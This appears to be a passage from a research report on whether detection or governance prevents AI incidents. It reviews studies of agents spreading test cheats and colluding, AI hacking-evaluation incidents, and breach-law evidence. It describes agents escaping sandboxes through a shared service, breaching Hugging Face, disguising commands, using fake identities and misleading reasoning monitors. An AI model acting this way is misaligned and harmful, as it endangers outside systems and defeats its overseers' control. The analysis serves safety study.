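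Detection may therefore work better if the organisation also controls what other agents see afterwards. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for cheating to spread when each agent learns from k earlier submissions that passed the tests:

R = k × θ / u

θ is the chance that an agent cheats successfully when exactly one of the k examples is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes honestly when none is. If cheats are rare at first, their share grows from one agent to the next when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25, so cheating spreads.

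A reviewer that removed half of the cheats and no honest work would halve R from 1.25 to about 0.63, and cheating would die out. If it also wrongly removed half of the honest work, R would stay at 1.25, because cheats would make up the same share of the examples as before. In Hu and colleagues' tests, separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the best ones rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers also missed more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the faulty tests.

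This calculation assumes that agents never see rejected work. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. Testing that is probably the most useful next experiment.

Vaid tested warnings from honest agents. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. Warnings therefore seem to work best before anyone approves the cheat.

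Starting afresh also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

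### Written rules and enforced penalties

The agents in Vaid's study had a written rule against cheating, and many broke it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one. Two AI agents ran competing firms and could raise profits by dividing the market between them. Each condition had 90 runs.

Without any rule, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. With a written ban, 44.4% did, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the third condition, a program watched the firms' output for signs of collusion and issued warnings, fines and occasional suspensions, and severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

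This is good evidence for combining detection with penalties, but it doesn't show what either would achieve alone. The program also looked for market concentration and specialisation, the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion at the end, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid those signs.

Written rules do better in some settings. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), putting a company's policy in the instructions cut violations by agents working alone from 286 to 122 of 300 risky cases.

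A weak penalty can make a rule less effective. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), a rule required purchasing agents to use environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the instructions didn't mention a fine, but only 34% of the time when they mentioned a $2,400 fine that was unlikely to be imposed. Five of the twelve models still complied every time. Some models seem to have treated the fine as a risk worth taking, whereas the agents in the market experiment actually had to pay.

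### From simulated teams to real organisations

These results apply most directly to companies that run teams of AI agents. Such a company could appoint one agent as safety lead and test whether this helps on its own tasks. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks where safety and business goals always conflicted. They measured unsafe programs and proposals in simulations, so the effect on the number of real incidents is unknown.

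These results apply less directly to human organisations. A safety lead in these experiments got its authority from a few lines of instructions, and no other agent resisted. A person with the same title may lack the time, or may have a manager who wants the product released. Like the agents, people can leave an alarm for someone else to handle when responsibility is unclear, but the same remedy may not work for them. Researchers can test people directly, as they have in randomised trials of security training for staff.

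Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Vaid compared a dedicated detector with an assigned role in the same trial. The safety reviews in the team experiment come closest, since reviewers inspected work and could send it back. But the reviewers were general-purpose agents and nobody measured their recall, so their failure is weak evidence about how a dedicated detector would perform. A fair comparison would give some teams a detector, some a safety lead, some both and some neither.

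Agents' statements about responsibility may also be a poor guide to their behavior. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), what agents said about who was responsible for a decision had little connection with how they had behaved.

In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 210 workplace tasks while changing the agents' supervisors, peers and memories. Replacing a supportive supervisor with one who pressed for unsafe shortcuts raised the share of runs with unsafe behaviour by 43 percentage points. Under a bad supervisor, peers who urged caution lowered that share by only about 6 points. When agents had memories that encouraged unsafe behaviour, adding both a supportive supervisor and cautious peers raised the share by 14.5 points, with increases in all six models. Luo and colleagues warn against assuming that agents and people behave alike for the same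 reasons.

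## What would have stopped past AI incidents?

Experiments with simulated teams leave out much of what decides how a real incident turns out, such as whether on-call staff take an alarm seriously. Another approach is to study past incidents and work out which safeguard would have stopped them.

### A survey of 52 incidents

Ng and colleagues reviewed 52 publicly reported AI incidents, dating from March 2016 (Microsoft's chatbot Tay) to January 2026. They identified the main kind of failure in each, then judged from the public record whether a layered harness could have blocked or contained it. The layers were input filters, permission checks, output filters, sandboxes and monitors that follow an agent's whole sequence of actions. They coded 40 incidents (77%) as fully preventable and 11 (21%) as partly preventable. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing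 AI CICERO, mainly to the model's own goals.

The 77% probably overstates what runtime controls would achieve, because Ng and colleagues asked what a "functional" layer would have done. A layer that covers the failure and works will prevent it almost by definition, but real detectors miss things. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If every layer had that miss rate, the layers would have stopped about 33 of the 40 incidents. (This is only a rough illustration, since a sandbox or a permission limit doesn't have to recognise anything.)

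The coding also does not count false alarms. It covers only incidents, so a filter that blocked every action by every agent would get a perfect score.

Ng and colleagues didn't code organisational measures as alternatives to the harness, although these could often have prevented the same incident. An output filter might have stopped Tay's offensive posts, but so might longer testing before release. Press reports linked a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business to a coding agent called Kiro, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Some classifications would count fixing those controls as governance, and others would count it as a runtime measure.

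Governance might also have prevented some of the incidents in the survey's 77%, not only those in the other 23%. If someone coded the same 52 incidents for governance and also found 40 of them preventable, at least 28 would be in both groups (40 + 40 − 52).

A second collection by Ng and colleagues shows the same overlap. It contains 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI presented work as correct or complete when it wasn't. For each, they named the least evidence that would have exposed the problem:

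| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Looking up a citation | 8 |
| Logs of what the system did | 8 |
| Running the tests | 7 |
| A person's approval | 5 |
| Checking the state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

This report counts human approval as governance, even when the harness prompts for it. Some of the other checks don't need a harness. For example, a New York lawyer filed a brief with six citations that ChatGPT had invented. Either software or the lawyer could have looked them up. Ng and colleagues also point out that where an agent had already destroyed something, checking its report would have exposed the false claim but not prevented the damage.

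The paper was written to argue for runtime controls, and it describes its survey as evidence of a recurring pattern rather than causal proof for each incident. Its coding is public, so critics can redo it. A fairer survey would use coders who don't know the hypothesis, rate technical and organisational measures separately, and look especially closely at incidents where an existing safeguard failed.

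The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which happened after the survey ended, was an incident of that kind. OpenAI had a sandbox, network controls and a monitoring tool. Under the survey's method, the breach would probably still count as fully preventable, since a working sandbox would have contained the agents.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The other, an internal research model, was responsible for most of the break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. But the agents could download software packages from a shared internal service, and they used it to post messages to each other.

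*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

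The technical report also dates the warnings and OpenAI's responses:

| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | Response | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team sees some of this and the message board | OpenAI reports no stop | Isolation, escalation |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that stopping is not required | Isolation, the decision to continue |
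| 4–7 July | Agents' activity crashes the shared service, and a monitoring system raises an alarm | OpenAI takes the service offline, repairs it and resumes evaluations on 7 July | Isolation, detection, escalation |
| 8–13 July | Agents get online again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | None until 19 July | Isolation, detection |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alarm about activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping runs about five and a half hours later | Isolation, speed of response |

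People noticed in May that the agents had got past the isolation, but the information seems not to have been escalated. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had found it again in June.

The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Responders worked out that agents were using the shared service both to exchange messages and to move through the network, but then advised against stopping the run. A more accurate detector would have added little to what they knew. It is less clear why the run continued. Staff may have lacked the authority to stop it, lacked a rule about when to do so, or had both and misjudged the risk. Naming an owner would fix only the lack of authority.

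This decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alarms its staff received that month. If there were 100, and 99 came from agents doing what a hacking test required, continuing may have seemed reasonable. It would still have been a mistake if a breach does far more harm than interrupting 100 tests.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough unless investigators had also dealt with the message board and the reason agents kept looking for a way out. OpenAI did pause later, when it took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes it knew about. But it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

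The test itself was part of that reason. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Removing tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable would have been a governance decision, made before any agent ran, and it might have prevented much of the search for shortcuts. It would also have made the test less informative about the hardest problems.

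An earlier response might also have led to a less dangerous model. The research model was still in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI found that in one of the training runs that produced this model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and were sometimes rewarded for it. Fixing this in May could have made later agents less likely to attack anything, which a monitor added in July could not do.

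Detection failed between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no internal alarm for those days, even though its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. The agent then found another route. An alarm when the first attempt was blocked would have given staff more than a day to act before the first break-in.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares this incident with those at Anthropic and Google and describes the problem as "detection without decisive escalation". He also blames fragmented ownership, in which research, security and outside partners each had part of the information. This diagnosis fits May and June well but the week of the breach less well, because nobody at OpenAI had an alarm to escalate that week.

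On 19 July, the security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. Because of this delay, agents were still running at 14:43, when they were reading 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's claims about what would have worked

After the incident, OpenAI tested some of its safeguards on the same kind of evaluation or on records of the agents' actions. The company makes three claims about what these safeguards would have achieved.

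- **Production settings.** In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its baseline when OpenAI used the software and standing instructions from its Codex product.
- **Automatic review.** Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested. This result is also preliminary.
- **Reasoning monitors.** OpenAI's current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

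The result for production settings is mostly evidence about instructions and harness design, and any effect of detection would be additional. The result is also a reduction relative to a baseline that OpenAI doesn't publish. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack infrastructure under the test settings. A reduction to 1% of that would still leave 10, which might be enough in an incident where agents shared what they found. OpenAI also removed many of the production safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable, so a test with everything switched on would have measured something else.

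Whether automatic review would have stopped the attack depends on what the agents would have done after a block. If the reviewer blocked 90% of dangerous actions and an attack needed five such actions, an agent with one try at each would almost never succeed. An agent that could keep trying, with an independent 10% chance each time, would get past each step in ten attempts on average. This incident involved many agents that kept trying and told each other what worked. OpenAI doesn't give the number of records it tested or the share of harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. Codex's automatic review also missed most of the out-of-scope actions in the deliberately ambiguous benchmark described earlier.

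The claim about reasoning monitors is the easiest to misread, because paging staff does not by itself stop an incident. OpenAI's staff already had an alarm two weeks before the breach, and the evaluation continued. A page with one day's notice would have helped only if someone had then acted differently. It might plausibly have been more persuasive than an alarm about network traffic, since the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were trying to do, but replaying the monitor can't test this.

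All three tests came after OpenAI knew what had happened. It had expanded its monitoring in response to the incident, and it says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. Good results on this incident are therefore weak evidence of how the monitors would perform on a new one.

Wijk and colleagues didn't check these claims. Their work covered the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and left out OpenAI's response and planned repairs. They did find that agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors receive. If that is right, its monitors would have had accurate records, but a company that relied on the agent's own transcript might not have.

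### A rule that makes stopping the default

OpenAI has since changed how staff should respond to alarms. Its monitoring system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

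In June, OpenAI's staff continued because they saw no need to stop. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to continue. Had a similar rule applied on 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents were reading the 956 secrets. (The alarm that day came from a general security tool, so this assumes that the rule would cover such tools too.)

The two 30-minute periods add up to about an hour. That is too slow for an attack that takes 27 seconds, but fast enough for one like the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator access across several clusters of machines.

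OpenAI also says it will specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart when a misaligned model causes an incident. Who approves a restart may matter as much as who can stop an activity, given what happened after 7 July. OpenAI also plans to define which signals require escalation and which teams must take part, so that an observation like the one in May is less likely to stay within one team.

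Too many false alarms could make these rules fail. Suppose staff receive 10 severe alerts a day, 9 of them false, and can rule out six of the false ones in time. They would have to interrupt legitimate work for the other three. Managers might then press staff to declare alerts false sooner, or raise the threshold for a severe alert. OpenAI could show whether this is happening by publishing how many severe alerts staff receive, what share lead to a pause and how long each pause lasts.

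Raftari proposes a direct test in which teams run matched exercises, some with stop thresholds fixed in advance and others using their judgement, and researchers compare the time from detection to containment. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with AI agents, although it would be much cheaper than waiting for real incidents.

### AISI, Anthropic and Google

Other organisations found similar incidents in their own hacking tests that summer. The incidents differed in how the agents reached the internet and in how long people took to notice.

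| Tests by | Route to the internet | Time until discovery | Response after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Agents got around a block | 8 days from first break-in to the alarm on 19 July | Began stopping runs after about 5.5 hours |
| AISI | Allowed on purpose | 3 days | Stopped all runs within about an hour |
| Anthropic and a partner | Open by mistake | About 3 months for incidents in April, 7 for one in January | Stopped all cyber evaluations the same day |
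| Google's partner | Open by mistake | About 2 months until Google heard | Informed the companies and changed its tests |

AISI's response was the fastest. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* states that staff ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm.

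General security tools, not detectors built for AI agents, raised both AISI's alarm and OpenAI's 27 June alarm. AISI stopped at once while OpenAI continued, which is about the closest comparison in the public record of two responses to similar detection. It suggests that being ready to stop is better. But AISI's staff quickly found an attack on outsiders, which left little doubt, whereas OpenAI's responders had seen activity that appeared confined to its own research systems.

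The hour was also only the last part of the incident. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. AISI did not monitor the evaluation as it ran, and says that doing so could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. During those days, the most important safeguard was someone outside AISI, a human maintainer of the open-source project who refused the code even after the agent had used fake identities to press for its approval.

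A detector also couldn't have corrected AISI's earlier decision to allow internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI admits that it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, according to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to the agent within the set limits.

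Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by its partner Irregular, a security firm. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the access open, so the agents didn't have to break out. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data.

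In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it before the registry's security systems removed it about an hour later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed either, until the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past runs. That review missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts, so it gave false reassurance that a better search method could not have prevented. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

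Anthropic's replay of its own safeguards is more informative than OpenAI's, because it includes failures:

| Safeguard | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's classifier | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read Claude's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 case |

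The reasoning monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. OpenAI's similar monitors might work well when an agent openly describes an attack but fail when its reasoning wrongly concludes that the attack is harmless. Auto mode's classifier also missed an incident, even though it doesn't receive the agent's explanations.

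Anthropic also restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, with altered evidence, to see whether they would act differently. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Mythos 5 carried on after hints that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clear written limits would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but might not have helped with Mythos 5.

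Isolation would have prevented the incidents in both cases. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Someone would have had to check the connection before the first run. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Google's case resembles Anthropic's, but much less about it is public. Irregular was testing Gemini in May when the model got into the protected systems of three real companies. *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case. In the other two, it used publicly exposed login details, according to Raftari. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, but it stopped only after getting in. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone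 awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini apparently took no information.

Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and decided it didn't have to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The incidents became public in September. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* adds that the affected companies were told and that testing procedures changed.

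An OpenAI model also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because a fictional target had the same name. Models from three developers therefore reached real systems through tests by the same partner. Anthropic's earliest case was in January. If someone had noticed it then and told Irregular, a check of its other tests might have prevented the incidents in April and May. The faults may not have been identical, and the public record on Gemini has too little detail to tell. Still, this is the strongest case here for reporting incidents quickly, though that would have required detection first, since nobody knew about the problem in January.

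### What a simulation can add

In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) simulated incidents like the Hugging Face breach. In their model, an outsider is harmed only if the agent looks for a forbidden shortcut, then escapes containment, gains usable access, keeps it for long enough, and avoids detection. They multiplied the probabilities of these five steps to get the probability of harm. They ran the model 100,000 times for each of four set-ups, drawing the strength of each control at random (a Monte Carlo simulation).

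| Set-up | Runs ending in an incident |
|---|---|
| Weak controls | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% |
| All four controls strong | 0.30% |

The model can't show that monitoring works better than isolation, because Ozer and colleagues chose every number themselves and placed monitoring in two of the five stages but isolation in only one. They say that the percentages are meaningful only within the model.

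In their equations, with every input at its average, strong isolation reduces the chance of escape from about 53% to 36%, or by roughly a third. Strong monitoring reduces risk more because it lowers both the chance that the agent keeps its access and the chance that it avoids detection, each by about a third. Together, these two reductions leave about 44% of the original risk, which matches the simulation result.

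The model also assumes that isolation is weak. Even with perfect isolation, an agent of average capability would escape about 29% of the time. That assumption may be reasonable for agents that can find unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's tests, where the agents used a connection that should never have been open.

Ozer and colleagues changed all the coefficients by up to 25% in 300 further trials, and the set-up with all four controls always had the fewest incidents. This further supports the modest conclusion that if an incident really needs several steps in a row, strengthening several steps helps more than strengthening one. The trials didn't test the choice of stages or the assumptions about which controls affect which stage.

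None of the four set-ups strengthens governance alone. Human approval is part of the authorisation control, which affects only the last stage and is strong only when the other three controls are too. The model does not separately represent the decision to stop after an alarm, which mattered so much in June. It does include task difficulty, but Ozer and colleagues gave it the same distribution in all four set-ups. At average values, their equations imply that halving task difficulty would make an agent about a fifth less likely to look for a shortcut.

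## What does research on ordinary computer security show?

Ozer and colleagues had to choose their own numbers because nobody has collected enough data on AI incidents and the safeguards that were in place. Researchers who study ordinary computer security have more data. A public list of announced data breaches goes back to 2005, insurers know which customers have filed a claim, and US states introduced breach laws in different years, so researchers can compare states with and without one. Studies using these data provide the closest available measurements of whether detection and governance reduce real incidents. But they aren't about AI agents, and many have the self-selection problem described earlier.

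### Security controls and insurance claims

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected studies that compare organisations' security measures with the incidents they suffered. They accepted only studies of real systems facing real attackers, with an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. They found 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from academic researchers, and extracted 128 results. The studies measured things too differently for the results to be averaged, so Woods and Seymour looked for security measures that ranked near the top in several studies.

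Reducing the *attack surface* came first. This means closing off anything outsiders could reach that the company doesn't need, such as unused network connections. Fast patching, or promptly installing fixes for known software flaws, came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. Those running software that its maker no longer supported were about 3.7 times as likely to file one.

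Part of a company's attack surface comes from its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A comparison that doesn't account for size can therefore make a large company look careless about security.

The insurance broker Marsh asked organisations which controls they had and linked their answers to claims. These are six of its results:

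| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing unneeded features and access) | 5.58 |
| Privileged access management (limits on powerful accounts) | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

If 10% of organisations without hardening filed a claim, a factor of 5.58 means about 1.8% of those with hardening did. The top two controls are what this report calls structural limits, and both did better than monitoring.

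But these figures probably overstate what each control achieves. If all six effects were real and independent, an organisation with all six controls would be about 144 times less likely to file a claim, which is hard to believe. Marsh tested each control separately, and organisations that have one control often have others, so each figure probably includes some of the benefit of the other controls.

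In another study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Ransomware is software that locks a company's files until it pays. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, and has no obvious effect on whether a company can restore its files without paying. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations with multi-factor authentication are better at security generally, which also helps them recover.

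The results for multi-factor authentication also differ greatly between individual accounts and whole organisations. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%, yet it had the smallest effect of the 11 controls that Marsh tested. This may be because organisations introduce it inconsistently, or because those in Marsh's sample face more skilled attackers. A company that protects 980 of its 1,000 accounts still has 20 unprotected accounts that an attacker can try. Similarly, an AI monitor may perform well on the agents it covers but do little for a company that also runs unmonitored agents.

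### How independent and complete the evidence is

Most of these figures come from insurers, brokers and security companies, whose reports aren't academically peer reviewed and often leave out details of the method. Microsoft and Google supplied the evidence on their own login protections. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the best-supported measures are mostly routine work, which is hard to sell as a product. This is a fair point about the overall ranking, but it doesn't make any particular figure reliable.

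The ranking also depends on what researchers can measure. They can scan a company's internet-facing systems from outside and find open connections or old software, but they can't see whether anyone reads its security alerts. Hardening and patching have more evidence partly because they are easier to study.

Academic reviewers have been more pessimistic. In *SoK*, Woods and Böhme show how simple correlations between security and harm can be spurious. According to a later review by Woods and Seymour, *SoK* concluded that an answer to which measures reduce harm was "unavailable based on current evidence". The later review reaches firmer conclusions, partly because it includes industry reports. Woods and Seymour acknowledge that few of the studies they found could test cause and effect and that none was a randomised trial.

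### Does monitoring reduce claims?

The evidence on monitoring comes entirely from questionnaires. In Marsh's data, device monitoring and "logging and monitoring" were the third and fourth most effective of the 11 controls, while systems that detect and prevent intrusions ranked in the middle. IBM's breach-cost study linked four kinds of monitoring to lower costs. Woods and Seymour conclude that monitoring matters, though less than hardening and patching, and that the evidence doesn't favour any particular type of monitoring.

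Insurance claims can fall even if break-ins don't, because a company that notices an infected computer before the attacker takes anything may have no loss to claim for. A drop in claims can therefore come entirely from faster response.

A survey of companies in Israel had a similarly encouraging result, but it is hard to attribute to detection. Among companies without a set of six basic controls, 80% reported an attack, compared with 42% of companies with the set. One of the six was software that detects and responds to attacks on individual devices. The others were strong passwords, updates, two-factor authentication, encryption and avoiding unsupported software. The study didn't report how much each control contributed, so most of the benefit could have come from the other five.

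### Breach notification laws

Breach notification laws require companies to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal data without permission. Like the AI reporting duties described earlier, they are meant to help victims protect themselves and to make companies more careful. California's law took effect in 2003, and 45 US states had one by the end of 2009.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used this gradual spread to estimate the laws' effect. It compared reports of identity theft in the 50 states before and after each law, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. The laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. A working version of the paper gave an estimate of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%.

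Romanosky and colleagues did not measure the laws' effect on reported breaches, because a disclosure law also changes how many breaches companies report. Victims could report identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, whether or not their state had a law. Publicity about the laws might have led more victims to report, but the result held when the researchers accounted for how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft.

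Romanosky and colleagues describe the 5.7% fall as a reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches, but their regression used reports of identity theft from all causes. In one survey they cite, 35% of identity fraud came from information under businesses' control. If the laws affected only this kind of fraud, it would have had to fall by about 16% to lower the total by 5.7%. Either the laws reduced it by much more than 5.7%, or something else contributed to the fall in the total.

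An effect this small is also easy to miss. In the blog post *Recommended*, Dissent (2010) republished Romanosky's account of why an earlier analysis with less data had found no clear effect.

The evidence on how the laws might work is mixed. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered. In another study, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored notification letters. Stricter laws, which cover more breaches or let victims sue, were no more effective than weaker ones.

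The details of a breach notification law may matter more than its overall strictness. Kesari (2024) compared states that adopted different provisions with weighted combinations of other states, a method called synthetic control. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10%, according to the abstract published by Public Citizen, while basic disclosure duties and a right to sue had small effects. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. Perhaps people who receive many letters about harmless breaches ignore the important ones, or perhaps the letters lead more people to report identity theft.

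Research that counts breaches is more negative. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws. *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) describes a similar analysis covering 2005 to 2019. That analysis takes its counts from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which lists publicly announced breaches. An increase in announcements could therefore hide a real fall in breaches, a problem that Romanosky and colleagues avoided.

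The two sets of results could also both be right. A notification law might help victims limit the damage without making companies harder to break into. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), another study of these laws, describes their effectiveness as "far from settled".

### Voluntary and required security in hospitals

Healthcare researchers can link breaches to unusually detailed records of the security technology that each hospital has. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, distinguished investments that hospitals made before a breach from those they made in response to one. The study covered 2,386 US hospitals over five years, according to Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

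Kwon and Johnson estimated *hazard ratios*, which compare the risk of a breach at any given time. In the version of their analysis that used estimated spending, each additional unit of proactive investment had a hazard ratio of 0.960, or a 4% lower risk. Reactive investment had a ratio of 0.998, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The appendix doesn't give the amount of money in one unit, so we can't tell from the 4% whether the investment was worth its cost.

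Proactive investment had less effect where a relevant law applied. Multiplying 0.960 by 1.032, the ratio for the interaction with the law, gives about 0.991, a risk reduction of roughly 1% per unit. Kwon and Johnson conclude that security investments work better when hospitals make them voluntarily. A hospital that invests voluntarily is more likely to choose what it needs than one under legal pressure, which may buy whatever satisfies the rule.

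But this isn't good evidence that security laws fail. In the same model, the law was associated with an estimated breach risk about 79% lower (hazard ratio 0.212) for a hospital with no such investment. If the law had already prevented many breaches, extra spending would have had fewer left to prevent. The estimate could also reflect other differences between states, since the study did not assign laws or investments at random.

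### Security that exists mainly on paper

A hospital can install a security system without training staff to use it or connecting it to its other systems. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, call this *symbolic* adoption and contrast it with *substantive* adoption, in which security becomes part of everyday work. They studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. For each hospital, they counted how many security technologies it had from a list that included firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection.

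Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more security technology were more likely to have a breach, the opposite of what they had predicted. To test whether breaches had led hospitals to buy the technology, they compared investments and breaches in different years, and the results hardly changed. They suggest that publicity about advanced security attracts hackers, or that more security technology signals more valuable data. Hospitals with better detection may also find more of their breaches.

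Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups, which they called symbolic and substantive. In the symbolic group, the link between security technology and breaches grew stronger over time. In the substantive group, the estimated risk of a breach levelled off after 2006, but more technology still did not significantly reduce breaches.

Angst and colleagues used a model to infer the two groups from the hospitals' breach histories, then labelled each group according to which hospitals were likely to belong to it. For example, for-profit, older and smaller hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group. Nobody observed whether staff in either group used the technology properly. The finding that the symbolic group had more breaches is therefore partly circular.

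The symbolic group was probably also small. By 2013, its predicted risk of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals had a breach that year, so if the prediction was accurate, the group contained at most about 320 hospitals, or 5% of the total.

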